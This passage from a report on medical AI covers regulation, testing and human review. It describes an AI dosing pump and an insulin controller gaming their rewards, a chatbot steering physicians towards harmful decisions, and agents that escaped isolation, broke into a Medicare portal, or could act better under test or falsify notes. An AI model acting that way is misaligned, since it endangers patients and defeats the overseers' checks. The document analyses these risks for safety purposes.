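Risk scores and image readers don't give doses, but developers can design them to withhold an answer. Challen and colleagues recommend this when the system has low confidence, lacks important information or receives data unlike its training data. Zhao adds that researchers often measure uncertainty without deciding how the system should respond, such as by collecting more information or passing the case to a person. Withholding answers helps with unfamiliar cases, but not with confident mistakes. The care-management score had all the data it needed to predict Helen's costs, and a network that detects chest drains may wrongly classify an undrained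 lung as healthy with high confidence.

### Fixed software and planned changes

A *locked* model is one whose parameters don't change during use. Locking suits the way the FDA regulates devices. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards. A manufacturer generally has to apply again to make a significant change.

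Since 2022, American law has also allowed a *predetermined change control plan*, in which the manufacturer describes future changes in its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that the plan describe the changes, explain how they will be developed and tested, and assess their effects. The guidance isn't legally binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan can face legal action.

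The FDA's 2024 version of the guidance gives the example of a monitor that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The monitor's plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as it still detects nearly as many real emergencies. Changes under a plan must stay within the device's intended use. If the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer can't advertise that ability without a new application, because the plan didn't include it.

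A plan can also cover *continuous learning*, in which software updates the model automatically. The 2024 guidance suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on these updates and recommends that they state whether all devices will change in the same way or each hospital's will adapt separately.

Only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had one of these plans, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The total number of authorised AI devices was about 1,450 in June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the company IntuitionLabs counted 1,614 entries on the FDA's list in September.

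About 96% of those 1,614 entries came through a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This comparison offers little protection against a bad proxy that the older device shares. The FDA has no authority over some software, including software for the administrative support of a health care facility. That exemption might cover a score that selects patients for extra nursing help, such as the care-management score, which is one of the clearest cases of misalignment in medicine.

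#### What locking prevents

Locking the model would stop Challen and colleagues' imagined heparin pump from learning to give the drug in pulses while treating a patient, and the messaging pump from learning which words keep people wearing it. It would also mean that the model tested before release is the same one patients get.

But locking preserves existing faults. Laidlaw and colleagues' insulin controller would be just as dangerous with its parameters fixed, because it learned during training to withhold insulin. A locked cost score keeps predicting cost, and a locked X-ray reader keeps relying on its shortcuts. A locked model can also develop new errors as patients and treatments change.

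Planned updates fix some of these errors, but they can't fix a wrong target if the plan uses that target to judge success. Suppose the makers of the care-management score planned to retrain it every year and release the new version if it predicted costs at least as well as the old one. Every update could pass that test without Helen getting a nurse.

Even a sensible measure can become misleading once people respond to the device. Suppose a monitor that predicts instability sounds 100 alarms, 60 of them for patients who would otherwise have become unstable, and staff keep 40 of those 60 stable. If the manufacturer counts an alarm as false whenever the patient stayed stable, it will count 80 false alarms, although only 40 were false. Retraining on these labels would train the monitor not to sound alarms for the patients its alarms had helped most. An update plan could prevent this by having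 doctors judge from the full record whether each alarm was justified.

#### The European dates

In the European Union, AI medical devices come under the AI Act's high-risk rules as well as the ordinary device regulations, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. These rules include duties on risk management and human oversight, but most of them don't apply yet because an amendment postponed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. Other parts of the Act already apply, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

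### What each stage of testing can reveal

Zhao arranges the evidence for a treatment policy as a six-rung ladder. The first rung is *formulation*, where researchers check whether the states, actions and reward make clinical sense. In *identification*, they determine whether the records can support a fair comparison between treatments, and in *estimation*, they calculate how well the policy should do. In *stress testing*, they look for conditions in which the policy fails. They then try it in real care in a *prospective study*, and gather *lifecycle* evidence by monitoring it after launch.

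The imagined heparin pump shows where on the ladder a wrong proxy would be detected. With four tests a day at fixed times, the pulses score 4 and the steady infusion scores 2, even though the pulses keep the patient in range for only 8 hours a day and the steady infusion does so for 20. If the nurses tested at random times, each test would have a one in three chance of finding the patient in range with the pulses, and a five in six chance with the steady infusion. The average daily score would be 4 × (1/3 − 2/3) = −1.3 for the pulses and 4 × (5/6 − 1/6) = 2.7 for the steady infusion.

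| Rung | What the team does | Does the fault show? |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Asks whether a good test result means good control all day | Yes, if someone asks about the hours between tests |
| Identification | Checks what the old records contain | Perhaps. The records have no results from between tests. |
| Estimation | Calculates the expected reward | No. The pulses win by 4 to 2. |
| Stress testing | Moves the tests to random times | Yes. The pulses lose by −1.3 to 2.7. |
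| Prospective study | Compares the two methods on patients | Only if the study measures more than the scheduled tests |
| Lifecycle | Monitors the pump in use | Yes, if staff look at the doses as well as the test results |

A wrong proxy takes the least work to find at the first stage, before anyone has trained a model, but it is easy to miss there because it usually looks reasonable. Stress testing is more reliable because no one has to guess in advance how the proxy will fail. Zhao recommends varying the reward as a main part of the analysis. If small changes lead to very different policies, Zhao writes, "the study has discovered a specification problem, not selected a winner". The care-management score would have failed a similar test, because changing its target nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group.

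A prospective trial is the strongest evidence that a treatment works, but only for the outcome it measures. Suppose a trial of the heparin pump reports the share of scheduled tests in range. The pulses would achieve 100% and the steady infusion 75%, so the pulses would appear to be the better treatment. Enrolling ten times as many patients would only make this wrong conclusion look more certain. A trial that counted bleeds and clots could reveal the problem, but it would need more patients because these events are rarer than out-of-range test results.

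Real studies often have this weakness. Zhao finds that research on health apps uses randomisation more often than research on intensive care, but frequently measures a short-term response instead of lasting health. A study of an app that sends exercise reminders might measure whether people walk more in the next half hour. Time in range, the measure used in the insulin trials, is much closer to what patients want but is still a proxy.

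Before a full trial, a hospital can run a system silently, feeding it live data without showing anyone its output. A silent run might have revealed that BEACON's score dropped when laboratory results went out of date. But it can't reveal harm that arises only when people act on a prediction, as in the radiotherapy example. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) cites an alert for acute kidney injury that performed well on old records but worsened patients' outcomes in real use.

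Many authorised devices have little evidence from the stronger kinds of study. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* cites a review of 691 devices, of which 1.6% had data from a randomised trial and fewer than 1% reported patients' health outcomes. Some of these devices do simple jobs that don't need a trial, but a shortcut or a poor target could go undetected in the others.

Tests of medical language models are often a poor proxy for clinical work. In Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, computer scientist Deborah Raji argues that exam questions don't measure the ability to do that work, and the article cites a review in which only 5% of evaluations used real patient data. A model can pass a medical exam and still summarize patients' records poorly, and the exam wouldn't reveal emergent misalignment in answers on other subjects.

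### Doctors as a check on the machine

Most medical AI gives advice, and a clinician decides whether to follow it. This protects patients only if the clinician notices bad advice. Challen and colleagues describe two reasons why clinicians may miss it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's guidance and stop looking for other evidence. It is reportedly strongest when the machine classifies a case as normal. *Automation complacency* is a failure to catch a machine's errors. It is most likely when the person is busy or near the end of a shift and the system is usually right, so making a system more reliable can make its remaining errors harder to catch.

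#### Unsafe doses in a simulated ward

Festor and colleagues tested how well doctors catch dangerous AI advice. They put 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, working monitors and a nurse played by a researcher. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, first alone and then after seeing an AI recommendation. The physicians also said whether they would stop each recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. Four of the six recommendations were safe and two were unsafe, which gave 152 safe and 76 unsafe cases.

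The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The first figure rises to 92% if it includes cases where they asked for a second opinion, which would probably have stopped the recommendation too. In half of the unsafe cases, the nurse then tried to change the physician's mind, and two junior physicians agreed to let an unsafe dose go ahead.

These results are encouraging, but the task was easier than real work. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves instead of using a real AI. They made the unsafe ones extreme, which they acknowledge may have inflated the stopping rate. The physicians had no time pressure, and they knew that nobody had yet tested the system on current patients.

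Unsafe advice was also far more common in the study than it would be in a usable product. Suppose a real system makes 1,000 recommendations, 10 of them unsafe, and doctors stop the same proportions of safe and unsafe ones as in the study. They would stop about 8 unsafe recommendations and 287 safe ones, so fewer than 3% of their interventions would prevent an unsafe dose. Doctors might well start to intervene less if they were nearly always wrong to do so.

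The team recorded eye movements for 19 of the physicians. These physicians looked at the AI's screen 37% more often when its advice was unsafe, but they didn't look more at its explanations or go back to the patient's chart and monitor. They seem to have recognised a strange dose without investigating what was wrong with it. That works for an extreme dose, but a slightly wrong dose may not look strange.

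#### Imperfect advice on difficult patients

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) used a real model whose advice was sometimes poor. For each patient, the model finds the 100 most similar cases in its records and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. On the records of 6,928 patients not used in training, its recommendations had a higher estimated value than the original doctors' decisions. This advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case, such as patients with abnormal results in many organ systems. The estimates used a form of importance sampling, so they share some of the weaknesses that Gottesman and colleagues found.

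The team then ran an experiment in which 228 American critical-care physicians each made decisions about four to six complex cases. The team randomly assigned each physician to one of three kinds of advice and withheld the advice in one case. Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment, and a choice counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that patient.

| Advice | Optimal choices | If physicians had always followed the advice |
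|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians given a single recommendation did much better than the model would have done alone, partly by adapting its advice. When the advice was poor, those who switched to a similar treatment, such as the same fluids with a different vasopressor plan, made an optimal choice far more often than those who chose a less similar one.

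Physicians' review offset much of the harm from poor recommendations, but none of the three groups did significantly better than physicians without advice, so the experiment doesn't show that physicians do better with the AI than without it. Physicians also relied on the model when they shouldn't have. Seeing a single recommended treatment made them more likely to choose it, by about as much when the advice was poor as when it was good. Those shown treatments to avoid sometimes avoided the best one because the model had wrongly listed it.

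The experts' ratings are also a proxy, as Sivaraman and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody knows which treatment would have saved each patient. If the model had found a better treatment that the experts didn't recognise as better, the experiment would have counted it as a mistake.

#### Advice that steers the doctor

In both experiments, the bad advice was a dose or a treatment that the doctor could compare with their own judgement. A conversation gives a system more ways to influence that judgement. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) found that 190 of 225 physicians made at least one harmful decision with an AI that steered them towards harm, and that 141 of those 190 reported nothing unusual about it.

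Human review is also weak against errors that are visible only across many patients. A doctor who sees Helen's score can't tell that the program systematically underrates people like her. The doctors who reviewed the real care-management score made little difference. An auditor with thousands of records can find this pattern. Hospitals need both kinds of review because they catch different errors.

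### Which safeguard stops which failure

The table assumes that each safeguard works as intended. "Trials" includes the earlier rungs of Zhao's ladder.

| Failure | Hard limits | Fixed software | Trials | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target, such as cost in place of need | No | No. It preserves the target. | Yes, if they measure health | Rarely for one patient, but an audit can find it |
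| Shortcut, such as a chest drain | No | No. It preserves the shortcut. | Yes, if they include patients without the cue | Sometimes. A radiologist can check the image. |
| Self-fulfilling prediction | No | No | Yes, if they compare patients treated with and without the score | Rarely. The outcome seems to confirm the score. |
| Missing data or confounding in treatment records | Only for extreme choices | No | Yes | Often for extreme doses, less often for subtle errors |
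| Reward hacking learned in training, such as withholding insulin | Only if the limits cover that behaviour | No | Yes, if they measure something other than the reward | Yes for obvious harm, but not for a slow drift |
| Reward hacking learned in use, such as heparin pulses | Yes, if they rule out pulses | Yes | Often too late. The behaviour may appear after the trial. | Perhaps, if someone reads the dosing log |
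| Emergent misalignment in a chatbot | Only if other software restricts its answers | No | Only if they include questions outside medicine | Yes for obvious malice, less often for subtle steering |

Fixed software prevents only one of these failures, although it makes every test more meaningful. Trials address more of the failures than any other safeguard, but for nearly all of them the trial must measure an outcome the developers didn't train on. A hospital could meet that condition by having someone other than the developers choose the outcome.

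### When the system is a general agent

Regulators have only begun to consider general systems in medicine. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI, which produces text or images, according to the Congressional Research Service. The FDA has since issued a discussion paper that covers such devices, including agents. In it, the FDA considers testing them somewhat as medical schools test doctors, with set tasks followed by confirmation in clinical use. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the test would apply to the finished device, not just the underlying model. The paper contains 26 questions and sets no rules. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* notes that some of the FDA's ideas for monitoring devices after launch may need new legal powers.

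Engineers can list the dangerous doses of one drug, but not every dangerous thing an agent could do with a computer. Hard limits can still work for an agent if engineers instead list the few actions it may take and block everything else, as with the assistant that renews prescriptions from a fixed list. This works only if the agent can't get around the block, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face got around their isolation from one another.

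Fixed software offers less protection for an agent than for an insulin pump, because an agent with fixed parameters can still learn from its own notes. Change control plans also depend on the boundaries of a device's intended use. MedTech Dive points out that these boundaries are harder to know for generative devices, because they may accept open-ended inputs and perform many tasks.

Trials become less reliable if the system can recognise a test and behave better during it. Testers could make trials resemble ordinary work as closely as possible, or keep checking the system long after its release.

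Reviewing every step would take too much time. Suppose an agent handles 200 patients a day and takes 30 steps for each. A doctor who spent ten seconds on each step would need almost 17 hours to check one day's work. The hospital could require approval only for risky steps, such as changing a drug, but somebody would have to decide in advance which steps are risky. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal started with a research request that few people would have marked as risky.

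Measuring patients' outcomes independently should remain useful even if the agent knows about it. If a registry outside the agent's control records deaths and strokes, the agent can't improve the figures by altering the hospital's notes or persuading a doctor that the patients are doing well. The agent could still improve them by turning away the sickest patients, so the registry would also have to include the people the hospital didn't admit.
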